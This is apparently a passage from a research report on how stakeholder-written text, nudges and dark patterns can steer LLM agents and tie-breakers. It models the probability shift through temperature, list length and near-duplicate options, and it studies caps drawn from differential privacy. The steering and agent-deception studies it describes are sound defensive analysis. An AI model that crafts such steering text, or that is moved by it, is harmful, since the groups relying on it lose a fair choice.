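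Nudges seem to have more effect when the options are close in merit. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that, in shopping experiments with AI agents, simple nudges dominated the agents' choices when price and ratings gave no basis for choosing. A model choosing among options that have all survived the same vote may often be in that situation.

### More reasoning, different weaknesses

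If nudges affect models because they answer too quickly, more reasoning should reduce the effect. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September with six models that used a simulated online grocery through a web browser. Each of 3,600 agents picked one of two products in six categories, with reasoning either switched off or set to high. The shop showed the products neutrally, preselected one, or labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

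Each product was the target for half the agents, so the baseline was about 50% for every model, regardless of which product it tended to choose. The table gives the estimated probability of choosing the target, first without reasoning and then with high reasoning.

| Model | Preselected product | Satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% → 73% | 99.7% → 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
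| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 48% | 98% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% → 88% | 83% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 99% | 97% → nearly 100% |

On average across the six models, reasoning reduced the pull of a preselected product from 92% to 86% and increased the pull of the satisfaction label from 96% to 98%. The change for preselection varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash went back to choosing at chance, so the nudge no longer worked on it, while GPT-5.4-mini and the two Claude models barely changed. For the label, most models were already so close to 100% that reasoning could add little.

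Halimeh and colleagues interpret this through the psychology of fast and slow thinking, in which deliberation weakens automatic influences and strengthens those that work through reflection. A simpler reading is that the two nudges differ in content. A ticked box gives no reason to prefer a product, but a label reporting high customer satisfaction does, if it is true. The agents could not check the label, so a seller who invented it would have gained just as much.

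In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) found that more reasoning can make web agents much easier to trick. They tested agents on pages with dark patterns, which are designs meant to trick users, such as pre-ticked extras and false urgency. The tricks worked on people 31% of the time and on the main agents 60% to 79% of the time. When they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 tokens to 16,384, the success rate of the tricks rose from 38% to 71%, but more reasoning made no difference with o3.

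In one example, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it was gone. With little reasoning, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With more reasoning, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible sign of a worthwhile product and bought the advertised air fryer.

Part of the increase probably comes from agents getting lost less often, since an agent that never reaches the checkout can't fall for a trick there. At the lowest reasoning limit, Gemini completed 16% of the tasks and fell for the trick in 38%, so at least 46% of its attempts ended with neither result. The same problem affects the comparison of model sizes. The tricks' success rate rose from 39% with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5-VL to 74% with the 72-billion one, but about half of the smallest model's attempts ended with neither result. The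 larger commercial models showed no clear upward trend, and GPT-5 fell for slightly fewer tricks than the older GPT-4o (71% against 79%).

Many dark patterns also lead to outcomes the user never approved, such as hidden charges, so those outcomes fall outside a permitted set. The category closest to steering is social proof, such as dubious reviews, which worked on people 18% of the time and on GPT-5 89%.

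### Does capability make a model easier or harder to steer?

More capable models may be easier to steer because they make better use of the prompt. The persona index and, with the reservation above, the Qwen results support this hypothesis. Bućan and colleagues also cite studies in which larger open models moved across a wider political range than smaller ones. In the grocery experiment, the satisfaction label multiplied the odds of choosing the target by about 108 for the three flagship models and by 18 for the three smaller ones.

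The opposing hypothesis is that capable models are harder to steer because they are better at identifying and discounting irrelevant text. Preselection in the grocery multiplied the odds by 16 for the smaller models but by only 4.6 for the flagships. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested whether persuasive messages could change six models' stated beliefs. The smallest model changed fastest, with 82.5% of its changes coming at the first message, and GPT-4o-mini was the most resistant. Suttle and Lillis cite earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. GPT-4o-mini was also the hardest to steer in GEO-BENCH, though nobody had searched for texts that would steer it specifically.

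These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the texts were different. Capable models moved more when the text was an instruction or looked like evidence, and less when it carried no information or argued against something they had already said. The grocery experiment is the best single piece of evidence because it found both patterns in the same six models. However, it had only three models in each size group, and Halimeh and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

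A sponsor's paragraph about a permitted option is mostly like the texts that look like evidence, because it offers reasons and the model has no correct answer to check them against. A group that switches to a more capable tie-breaker should therefore expect less trouble from defaults and list order, but not necessarily from well-written claims. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever changed its answers when the options were reordered, which fits the prediction about list order. The prediction about claims is less certain, because none of the experiments on claims and nudges in this section used a model that recent.

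Developers could try to train models to be less susceptible to steering, but the training may also make them less responsive to useful information. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that models trained to resist misleading cues also made less use of helpful ones, and that the protection weakened when the cue came after the list of options instead of before it. A tie-breaker trained this way might ignore a sponsor's empty praise, but it would also be more likely to ignore that D costs half as much as A.

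## How do temperature and the number of options change the shift?

A group can set its tie-breaker's temperature, and its voting rule determines how many options the model chooses among. Both affect how much probability a given text can shift. The softmax formula gives the size of each effect if the text changes the logits by the same amount at every temperature and in every list of options. Real models only partly satisfy this assumption.

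### One formula for both effects

Suppose a text adds b to the target option's logit and leaves the other logits alone. Softmax divides every logit by the temperature T, so the target's log-odds rise by b/T. If its baseline probability at that temperature is p, its new probability is

$$q = \frac{p\,e^{b/T}}{1 - p + p\,e^{b/T}}$$

The shift, q − p, is small when the target starts near 0 or near 1. It is largest when the target starts as far below even odds as it finishes above them. Its log-odds then go from −b/2T to b/2T, which gives

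$$\max_p\,(q - p) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{b}{4T}\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its input when the input is small and never exceeds 1. For the sponsor's paragraph, with b = 2 and T = 1, the ceiling is 0.462, reached when an option's probability rises from 0.269 to 0.731. A weak text with b = 0.2 can shift the probability by at most 0.05. If a text also lowers every rival's logit by b, the change in log-odds doubles and the ceiling becomes tanh(b/2T). Any limit on b would therefore also limit the shift.

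*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* also found large shifts near even odds. When products had the same price and rating, nudges moved choices between them by 10 to 60 percentage points on average in 14 of 17 models.

### Temperature in the running example

Lowering the temperature multiplies the text's effect on log-odds, but it also widens the baseline gap between D and the more likely options. The table shows the result for the sponsor's paragraph (b = 2) and for a text half as strong (b = 1).

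| Temperature | D's baseline | D with b = 2 | Shift | D with b = 1 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.346 | 0.183 | 0.243 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.451 | 0.351 | 0.232 | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.653 | 0.620 | 0.203 | 0.170 |
| 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature increases the effect of a text that adds more than ln 4 (about 1.39) to D's logit, which is enough for D to overtake A. If a text adds less than that, its effect eventually shrinks as the temperature falls. The weaker text has its largest effect, 0.17, at a temperature of about 0.5.

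Lowering the temperature to make decisions repeatable protects a group from weak texts but leaves it fully exposed to strong ones. A stakeholder who tests hundreds of paragraphs will probably submit a strong one. Raising the temperature reduces the strong text's effect, but it also moves all the options toward equal chances, until the choice is nearly random.

The best text can also differ between temperatures, so a search at one temperature can miss the text that works best at another. Suppose one paragraph adds 1.3 to D's logit, and another adds 1.15 to D's logit and subtracts 0.3 from A's. At temperature 1, the first is slightly better for the sponsor, raising D's probability to 0.290, compared with 0.284 for the second. Near temperature 0, the first has no effect because A still has the highest logit, while the second makes the model choose D every time.

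*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) provides a rough test of the 1/T rule. A model had to infer from a signal which of two boxes somebody had selected, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its choices. Under the rule, doubling the temperature should halve the slope, but the slope fell by only about a third, from 13.25 at temperature 0.5 to 8.93 at temperature 1. This doesn't refute the rule, because pooling scenarios in which the model's logits differ for unrelated reasons would flatten the curve more at the lower temperature. But it suggests that a group should test the rule on its own model before relying on it.

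### Cutting off unlikely options

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The system then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) gives the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models as a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20.

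In the running example, a temperature of 0.6 gives D a probability of 0.049. The other three options have a combined probability of 0.951, just over the top-p limit, so the program drops D. A text that adds as little as 0.02 to D's logit restores it with a probability of about 0.05. The sponsor's paragraph raises D's probability from 0 to 0.590, a shift of 0.590, whereas the shift would have been 0.541 if the program had cut nothing.

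A stricter top-p limit creates a larger jump. With a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.85, texts that add less than 0.46 to D's logit leave its probability at 0, while a slightly stronger text raises it to 0.15. A few words may therefore be enough to make an option that never appears in the baseline runs appear regularly.

### When the model reasons first

The formula assumes that temperature acts once, on the logits of the options. In a model that reasons before answering, temperature also acts on every word of the reasoning. Suppose the model can follow seven lines of reasoning. One has a probability of 0.4 and always ends in A, while the other six each have a probability of 0.1 and always end in D. At temperature 1, the model chooses D 60% of the time.

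Temperature rescales the probabilities of the lines of reasoning. Lowering it to 0.5 favours the single most likely line, and the probability of D falls to 27%. If temperature rescaled the final probabilities instead, D would rise to 69%. Near temperature 0, the model never chooses D. A text that works by giving the model many different reasons to choose D could therefore lose its effect at low temperature, even if D is the most common choice at temperature 1.

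*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) describes this problem in simulated shopping. In an example with nappies, temperatures below 1 exaggerated the leading brand's share and temperatures above 1 evened out the shares, as the formula predicts. But the paper also warns that, at any temperature other than 1, the probabilities at the word where the model names its choice may not settle on the true shares, because temperature has already influenced the earlier words. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models could solve some hard questions only at particular temperatures, which is also hard to explain if temperature only rescales the probabilities of the final answers.

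Users have little or no control over temperature in some of these models. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol has no temperature setting. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that where a setting exists, providers usually recommend 0.6 to 1, partly because a reasoning model can get stuck repeating itself at low temperature.

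### Asking a model for a random pick

Raising the temperature can weaken a model's preference for one option without turning the choice into a fair lottery. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit 1,000 times at each of three temperatures. It chose 7 every time at temperature 0, about 70% of the time at its default temperature of 0.7, and about 40% of the time at 1.5.

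These figures are consistent with simple rescaling. Given a 70% share for 7 at temperature 0.7, the formula predicts a share of 32% at 1.5 if the other nine digits were equally likely, and 60% if only one other digit had a substantial probability. Raising the temperature weakens the model's preference for 7 as expected, but the preference is too strong to disappear. When the researchers told the model to choose randomly between Trump and Biden, it picked Biden almost every time at temperature 0 and still more than half the time at 1.5.

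Showing the model its own earlier answers worked better. When asked to choose randomly among four options, GPT-4o picked its favourite 77% of the time when each request was separate and 29% of the time when it could see its earlier answers. For questions about preferences, which are closer to a choice among permitted options, the favourite's share fell only from 89% to 68%.

Results for coin flips are similar. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) asked six models to flip a fair coin. Llama 3.1 answered heads every time at every temperature from 0 to 1.5, and Llama 3 did so up to temperature 1. GPT-4 answered heads 93% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 80% at 1.5.

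A change of wording could matter more than temperature. At temperature 1.5, a Qwen model began its sequences of coin flips with heads 47% of the time when the prompt mentioned heads first and 91% when it mentioned tails first, a shift of 0.44 even though neither wording gives a reason to prefer either side. However, about two thirds of Qwen's responses at that temperature were unusable, so this estimate comes from an unusual subset. With GPT-3.5, mentioning tails first had the opposite effect, lowering the share of sequences that began with heads from 76% to 50%.

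High temperatures cause such failures because they also make irrelevant words more likely. A program that reads the logits of the permitted options and applies the temperature only to those would avoid the failures, but it would not remove the underlying preference. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* tested temperatures up to 10 and many top-p and top-k settings, and the models still failed statistical tests of whether they were sampling evenly.

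In ordinary forced choices, temperature often makes little difference. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared temperature 0 with the recommended settings for eleven models and found no significant change in any. Turning on reasoning left 90% to 97% of choices unchanged. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the higher of two numbers in 69% to 70% of cases at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 75% to 79%.

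Large gaps between logits would explain these results. If one option's logit is 5 higher than the other's, the model picks that option 99.3% of the time at temperature 1, so lowering the temperature removes little randomness. A tie-breaker like this behaves at temperature 1 much like the bottom row of the table, where a text either changes the winner or has almost no effect.

Raising the temperature does not reliably stop a model from choosing by something unrelated to merit, such as list position. *PriceBench* (2026) tested five small booking agents that chose by list position, and four of them still did so at temperature 0.7. The fifth became less predictable, but price had little more influence on its choices.

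Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tried to correct the bias with verbalised rejection sampling. An ordinary program proposes a 0 or a 1 at random, and the model either accepts the proposal or rejects it and gets another. Suppose the goal is to produce 1 with probability 0.3 and the program proposes each value half the time. If the model accepts every 0 and 43% of the 1s, about 30% of the accepted values are 1s.

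Using default temperatures throughout, the researchers compared the model's actual rate with each of 101 target probabilities. Llama-3.1-70B's average error was 0.196 when it produced the values itself and 0.060 with the new method. The method also reduced the error in the other three models tested, usually by more than half.

This doesn't help much with tie-breaking. When the options should be equally likely, the model should accept every proposal, so all the randomness comes from the program and the group could use the program alone. When the options should have unequal chances, the model still has to decide whether to accept each proposal. A stakeholder's text might influence that decision, but the experiment didn't test this.

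### Longer lists of equal options

With n equally likely options, the target's baseline probability is 1/n. The table shows the effect of the same text, with b = 2, on lists of different lengths.

| Options | Baseline | With the text | Shift at T = 1 | Ratio to baseline | Shift at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 1.8 | 0.482 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.711 | 0.461 | 2.8 | 0.698 |
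| 10 | 0.100 | 0.451 | 0.351 | 4.5 | 0.758 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.280 | 0.230 | 5.6 | 0.692 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.069 | 0.059 | 6.9 | 0.345 |

The shift is largest with about four options and falls as more are added, while the ratio of the target's new probability to its baseline keeps rising toward e², or 7.39. With ten options, the target starts at 0.10 and gains 0.351, the same as D in the running example. In this model, the number of options affects the shift only by changing the target's baseline.

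The shift is largest when the list has about 1 + e^(b/2T) options, which is 3.7 at temperature 1 and 8.4 at temperature 0.5. A stronger text raises this number, as a lower temperature does. A long list therefore offers some protection against weak texts at ordinary temperatures, but much less at low temperature, where the same text still shifts the probability by 0.345 in a list of 100.

### Does adding an option change the other logits?

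With fixed logits, adding an option to a softmax doesn't change the odds between any two others, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used about 300,000 requests to test whether Jev, the model that returns a probability for each option, has this property. They had Jev identify a customer's intent or a news topic, first with only the correct label and the strongest wrong one as options, then with other labels added.

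Adding one option changed the log-odds between the original two by 0.20 to 0.52 in the two main datasets, after subtracting the variation between identical requests. These root-mean-square figures measure the typical size of a change, regardless of direction. Even an unrelated option that received at most 0.1% of the probability changed the log-odds by 0.20 or more. The typical change grew steadily as the list got longer, reaching 0.80 to 1.02 with 255 options. For comparison, the sponsor's paragraph changes D's log-odds by 2.

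The researchers also tested two small models on the questions where both original labels were plausible. Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, hardly changed its odds (0.01 to 0.03). Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which had all the options in its prompt, changed them by 0.70 to 1.10 when one option was added. An ordinary language model used as a tie-breaker also has the whole list in its prompt, so it may be closer to Qwen3.5-4B-Base. However, a small model without instruction training is a weak guide to a current one.

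The baseline for steering therefore has to be measured again whenever the list changes. Someone who can get another option onto the list may also be able to help D without writing anything about D. When the added label resembled the wrong answer, it took probability mainly from that answer and raised the correct label's log-odds by 0.10, or by 0.18 if the new option came first. These effects are small compared with the paragraph's effect, but nobody had searched for the most effective option to add.

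Rajput and colleagues kept the scores independent of the list by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The typical change fell below 0.02, but choosing the highest-scoring option gave the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often. A persuasive description could still raise its own option's score.

Song and colleagues found that reordering the options changed Jev's choice 68% to 74% of the time on questions with 32 options and about 21% of the time on questions with four, but the two groups contained different questions.

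### Hundreds of options

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same and increased the number of options from 5 to 160. Each question had one correct answer, and the tasks included finding a relevant passage and diagnosing patients from medical records. On 1,000 passage-finding questions, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini. On the medical task, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98.5% with five options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

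Longer prompts alone don't explain this. When the researchers added irrelevant text (up to 7,520 tokens) instead of more options, accuracy on the passage task barely fell and sometimes rose, and accuracy on the medical task fell by at most 8.5 points.

Two things changed as the lists grew longer. First, the gap between the correct answer's score and the next-best option's score shrank, mostly because the correct answer's score fell. In Llama and Phi, the average gap on the passage task became negative by 160 options. Second, the models chose more often from the start of the list. With 160 options on the medical task, Llama made 81% of its picks from the first fifth of the list, Phi 69% and Qwen 46%. A correct answer placed late in the list was less likely to outscore a high-scoring option placed before it.

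The accuracy results don't establish that steering gets easier as lists grow. Smaller gaps suggest that a weaker text could change the winner, but the researchers never changed an option's description, and a text's effect on its own logit may shrink as the list grows, just as the score of the correct answer did. A text near the end of the list might have hardly any effect. The target also competes with more options, which lowers its baseline. And a permitted set has no correct answer, so there may be no clear lead to shrink.

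A model that searches a marketplace may not consider most of the options. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation of AI agents buying from AI businesses, most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Their choices generally got worse with more results, and they tended to accept early proposals. In such a market, a seller has to get noticed before a better description can help.

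### Remedies that could make steering easier

Lin and colleagues tested two ways of handling long lists. In the first, the model picks a winner from each of several small groups, then repeats the process with the winners until one option remains. In the second, the model picks from the full list in several random orders, then chooses among its picks. In one test with 160 options, Llama's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.0% with groups and to 76.5% with shuffled lists. But when they repeated the shuffling method on the same task with five random seeds, Llama's accuracy averaged only 54.4%. They don't reconcile the two figures, so the size of the improvement from shuffling is uncertain.

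Both methods could amplify the effect of a stakeholder's text, because the model reads the text more than once before choosing. One example assumes 16 equally good options, a temperature of 1, a text with b = 2, and no effect from order.

| Procedure | Target without the text | Target with the text | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from all 16 | 0.063 | 0.330 | 0.268 |
| Groups of four, then a final | 0.063 | 0.506 | 0.443 |
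| Five shuffled lists, then a final | 0.063 | 0.629 | 0.566 |

With groups, the target has to win two contests, each among four options, and the text raises its chance in each from 0.25 to 0.711. With shuffled lists, the target has five chances to reach the final, where it again has an advantage. These results are calculated rather than measured, but they suggest that a team using either method for accuracy should measure the shift for the whole procedure, because testing a single request would underestimate it.

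### Near-duplicate options

Fixed logits give odd results when two options are nearly the same. In a classic example based on an objection by the economist Gérard Debreu, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. A blue bus, identical except for its colour, then starts running on the same route. With fixed logits, each option now has a probability of one third, so driving falls from 50% to 33%. A sensible prediction would leave driving at 50% and divide the rest between the buses.

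The difference matters if a stakeholder can submit several versions of one proposal. Suppose D's sponsor gets a near-copy of D into the permitted set. With fixed logits, the copy raises the probability that the model chooses either version from 0.10 to 0.182 without the paragraph, and from 0.451 to 0.622 if the paragraph is attached to both. If the model treats the two versions as a single option, the copy doesn't help the sponsor.

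Jev came closer to treating a wrong answer and its paraphrase as one option. When Rajput and colleagues added the paraphrase, the wrong answer's total share across both versions rose from 34.4% to 36.0%. Fixed logits would have raised it to about 51%. The paraphrase received about a third of the total.

In a model like this, a stakeholder therefore gains little by adding a copy of their own option, but could benefit from adding a copy of a rival's. Suppose A leads D by 0.45 to 0.40, and a paraphrase of A takes a third of A's probability. A drops to 0.30, so a tie-breaker that always picks the most likely option now picks D, even though D's probability hasn't changed.

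Ordinary language models may behave differently. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked four model judges to choose the best of three answers. Two answers came from unrelated models, A and B. The third came from either another unrelated model or a close relative of A, such as the next version of Llama. Using the relative raised the log-odds of choosing B's answer over A's by 0.10 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). The increase would have been 0.69 if A and its relative were equally good and the judges had treated their answers as one option.

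Part of that 0.10 may also come from sibling models doing well on the same prompts. In a comparison within each prompt, the increase was only 0.03, and the interval included zero. These judges were therefore close to the fixed-logit prediction, under which extra copies do help their sponsor. The two experiments don't contradict each other, though, because sibling models' answers differ from each other more than a proposal differs from its paraphrase.

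A model may also be easier to steer between options that are nearly identical. In 1.8 million human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, Bakshi and colleagues found that the log-odds of one version of a model beating another were 1.37 times as large as the models' overall scores implied, so a predicted win rate of 70% became 76%. One explanation is that people judge similar answers on the few details that differ. Lowering the temperature has the same effect of raising every log-odds value by a constant factor, so a small advantage in wording would count for more. The tool experiments fit this pattern. When two tools were otherwise identical, adding a single assertive sentence to one led the model to use it nearly every time.

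A voting rule can't be relied on to remove the copies. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) examines whether adding or removing a near-copy of a candidate changes who wins under several voting rules. It finds that a weak form of independence from near-copies holds for more than 90% of the candidate pairs in its data. But a rule can be independent in this sense and still return D and its copy as tied winners, so a win for either version should count as a win for D's sponsor.

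### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have searched for the most effective text separately at several temperatures or for several numbers of permitted options. *Advertising to Agents*, described earlier, tested optimised tool descriptions with two tools and with five. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) optimises descriptions of deceptive tools and also varies the number of legitimate tools available to the model. The temperature studies measured habits and preferences when no stakeholder was trying to change them.

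An experiment could use 20 decisions, each with 32 options approved by a vote. It would test each decision with lists of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, where every longer list contains the shorter ones. The target option would stay the same across these lists and appear equally often in each part of the list. The stakeholder could write up to 100 words, under the same rules about truth and instructions in every condition.

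The experimenter would run a new search for each combination of list length and temperature, using the same search budget each time, and retest the winning text on fresh samples. Each winning text should also be tested in all the other conditions. If the text found at temperature 1 works nearly as well at 0.5 as the text found at 0.5, later experiments can reuse it instead of repeating the search.

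If a model answers with a single token and its logits are available, the experimenter can calculate the results at every temperature from one set of requests. A reasoning model has to be run again at each temperature. If the formula holds, the change in log-odds should be proportional to 1/T, but a reasoning model may well depart from this. At a fixed temperature, the change in log-odds should stay the same as the list of options grows. If it shrinks, longer lists protect the group more than the table of equal options suggests.

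Long lists need more runs. An option with a baseline probability of 1/32 appears only about 12 times in 400 runs, too few to estimate its log-odds well. About 3,200 runs would produce 100 appearances and a standard error of 0.1 in the log-odds. The main result should be the target's shift rather than the total variation distance, because sampling noise inflates estimates of that distance more as the list grows.

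Repeating the 16-option condition with groups of four and with shuffled lists would test whether either procedure increases the shift. Replacing one rival with a paraphrase of the target or of the leading option would test the prediction about duplication. Researchers should record unusable answers separately at every temperature, since a setting that appears to reduce steering may only be producing more unusable answers.

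## Can the movable probability be capped in advance?

A search gives only a lower bound on the maximum shift, so an upper bound has to come from how the procedure uses the text. The best-developed method comes from privacy theory, where a closely related question is how much one person's data can change the output of a computation.

### Differential privacy and the exponential mechanism

A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data never multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by more than $e^\varepsilon$:

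$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

Here x and x' are inputs that differ in one person's data, and S is any set of outcomes. When ε is small, someone who sees the output learns little about that person. For steering, x would be the prompt with the stakeholder's text, x' would be the prompt without it, and S could be the single outcome "D wins". At ε = 0.1, no text could raise D's probability from 0.10 to above about 0.111.

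The standard private way to choose from a list is the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar (2007) introduced in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. It gives each option a score u and picks option i with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,u_i}{2\Delta}\right)$$

Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change any option's score. Softmax sampling at temperature T is the same as the exponential mechanism when the scores are logits and ε = 2Δ/T.

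The resemblance does not provide a guarantee by itself, because an ordinary language model has no known Δ. One paragraph may add 2 to D's logit and another may add 20. Without a limit on how much the logits can change, ε has no limit either. Testing many texts to estimate Δ would only produce another lower bound.

### From a limit on logits to a limit on the shift

Suppose the procedure ensures that no text can change any option's logit by more than d. The best text for D's sponsor then raises D's logit by d and lowers every rival's by d, which multiplies D's odds by $e^{2d/T}$. Putting this change into the tanh ceiling derived earlier gives

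$$q_D - p_D \le \tanh\left(\frac{d}{2T}\right)$$

For d = 0.5 and T = 1, the cap is 0.245. An option that rises from 0.378 to 0.622 reaches this cap. The same argument applies to the odds of any group of options, so the cap also holds for total variation distance.

| Limit d on each logit | Cap at T = 1 | Cap at T = 0.5 | Most D can gain from 0.10 at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
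| 0.25 | 0.124 | 0.245 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.462 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0.351 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.964 | 0.758 |

Near temperature 0 the cap approaches 1, because a tiny change in the logits can put another option first. So a group that wants this protection has to accept some randomness.

Differential privacy alone would give a looser cap. By a relation in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023), an ε-private procedure can have a total variation distance of up to tanh(ε/2), which is 0.462 at ε = 1. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (Dong, Durfee and Rogers, 2019) uses a stronger property of the exponential mechanism called bounded range. Plain differential privacy allows one option's probability to rise by a factor of $e^\varepsilon$ while another's falls by the same factor. Bounded range requires the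 logarithms of all these factors to fit in a window of width ε, so if one option's probability rises by the full factor, no other's can fall. This halves the effective ε and brings the cap back to 0.245. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) uses the same definition of bounded range.

Dong and colleagues also point out that sensitivity can overstate a text's influence. A text that adds 11 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the shift in probabilities depends on how much the changes differ across logits. If a text can raise logits by up to d but can't lower any, the cap falls to tanh(d/4T), or 0.124 in the example.

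### Less influence, less reason to lie

McSherry and Talwar observed that people with little effect on an outcome have little to gain by lying about their preferences. Pai and Roth (2018) quantify this in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and ε is at most 1, nobody can gain more than 2ε by misreporting. This is because a misreport multiplies expected utility by at most $e^\varepsilon$, and $e^\varepsilon - 1$ is at most 2ε when ε is between 0 and 1.

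At ε = 1 this limit is 2, which is useless because no gain can exceed 1. Combining the total variation cap with the earlier utility bound gives a limit of 0.245 instead.

Even that may be too much. In the four-voter example, the false ballot benefits the voter who casts it if D beats A more than 60% of the time. If the two start out even, a text limited to d = 0.5 can still raise D's chance of beating A to 73.1%. The group would have to set d at about 0.2 to remove this voter's reason to lie.

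The protection also weakens when people cooperate. Pai and Roth's limit for a coalition of k people is 2kε. Likewise, three briefs that can each change a logit by 0.5 can together change it by 1.5, which raises the cap to 0.635. A sponsor who submits briefs under three names gets the same advantage, so the limit has to apply to all of one party's briefs combined, and the group has to know who wrote each brief.

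Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that if no report has much effect on the outcome, every lie is nearly optimal, just as honesty is. They add that a particular lie can even be slightly better than the truth in every case. A smaller ε weakens the reason to lie but makes the choice itself worse, and the theory gives no rule for choosing ε.

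They solve this by occasionally running a different mechanism, in which lying can leave a person worse off. In their example, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes and asks people which they prefer. It usually uses the exponential mechanism, which is most likely to choose the pair with the highest total welfare. Occasionally it picks a pair at random instead and assigns each person to whichever of the two they claimed to prefer. A false ranking can't change which pair is picked at random, but it can put the person who gave it in the programme they like less.

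Honesty is strictly best if

$$q\,\tilde p\,\gamma \ge 2\varepsilon$$

where q is the probability of running the second mechanism, $\tilde p$ is the lowest probability it gives to any pair needed to expose a lie, and γ is the least a lie costs when such a pair comes up. With three equally likely pairs, γ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the second mechanism has to run at least 20% of the time. In a large population ε can be much smaller, so this share can shrink toward zero.

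Pai and Roth describe another solution, which is to make reports binding. In an auction for software, a buyer who claims to value a copy at \$50 would have to buy it at any price up to \$50, so exaggerating becomes risky.

A group that only wants to limit steering doesn't need its sponsors to strictly prefer honesty. But the objection still matters, because a cap limits the influence of good reasons as well as bad ones. A sponsor who knows that D costs half as much as A has less reason to say so if the fact can hardly affect the choice. Binding claims would help here too, because the group could hold D's sponsor to the price stated in the paragraph.

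### Clipping the effect of a text

To enforce a limit on the logits, a program can compare the model's logits with and without the text, then cut the difference down to size. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, do this to generate documents that resemble confidential ones without revealing any of them. For each new token, their program follows these steps:

1. Compute the logits without any confidential document. These are the public logits.
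2. For each of B documents, compute the logits again with only that document in the prompt.
3. Subtract the public logits and clip each difference to between −C and C.
4. Average the clipped differences, add the average to the public logits, and sample a token.

Adding or removing one document then changes each logit by at most C/B. In a tie-breaker, the documents would be the stakeholders' briefs. With four briefs and C = 2, the limit d is 0.5. If D's sponsor adds 2 to D's logit and the other three briefs are neutral, the average increase is 0.5, and D's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.155, instead of the 0.451 that the full increase of 2 would give.

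Clipping the difference distorts the choice less than clipping the logits themselves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) clip the logits in *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting*, a method for rewording sensitive parts of a user's query. If a tie-breaker clipped every logit to a range 0.5 wide, with A's logit at the top, D's probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.205 even without any sponsor text. Vinod and colleagues found that clipping differences at about 1 left more than 95% of them unchanged, whereas clipping the logits themselves required a limit of about 8.

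Top-k and top-p cut-offs can break the guarantee, because a text that restores a dropped option raises that option's probability from zero, which is an infinite ratio. Vinod and colleagues avoid this by using the public logits to decide which tokens to keep, with a margin of 2C/B. A tie-breaker with four options can keep them all.

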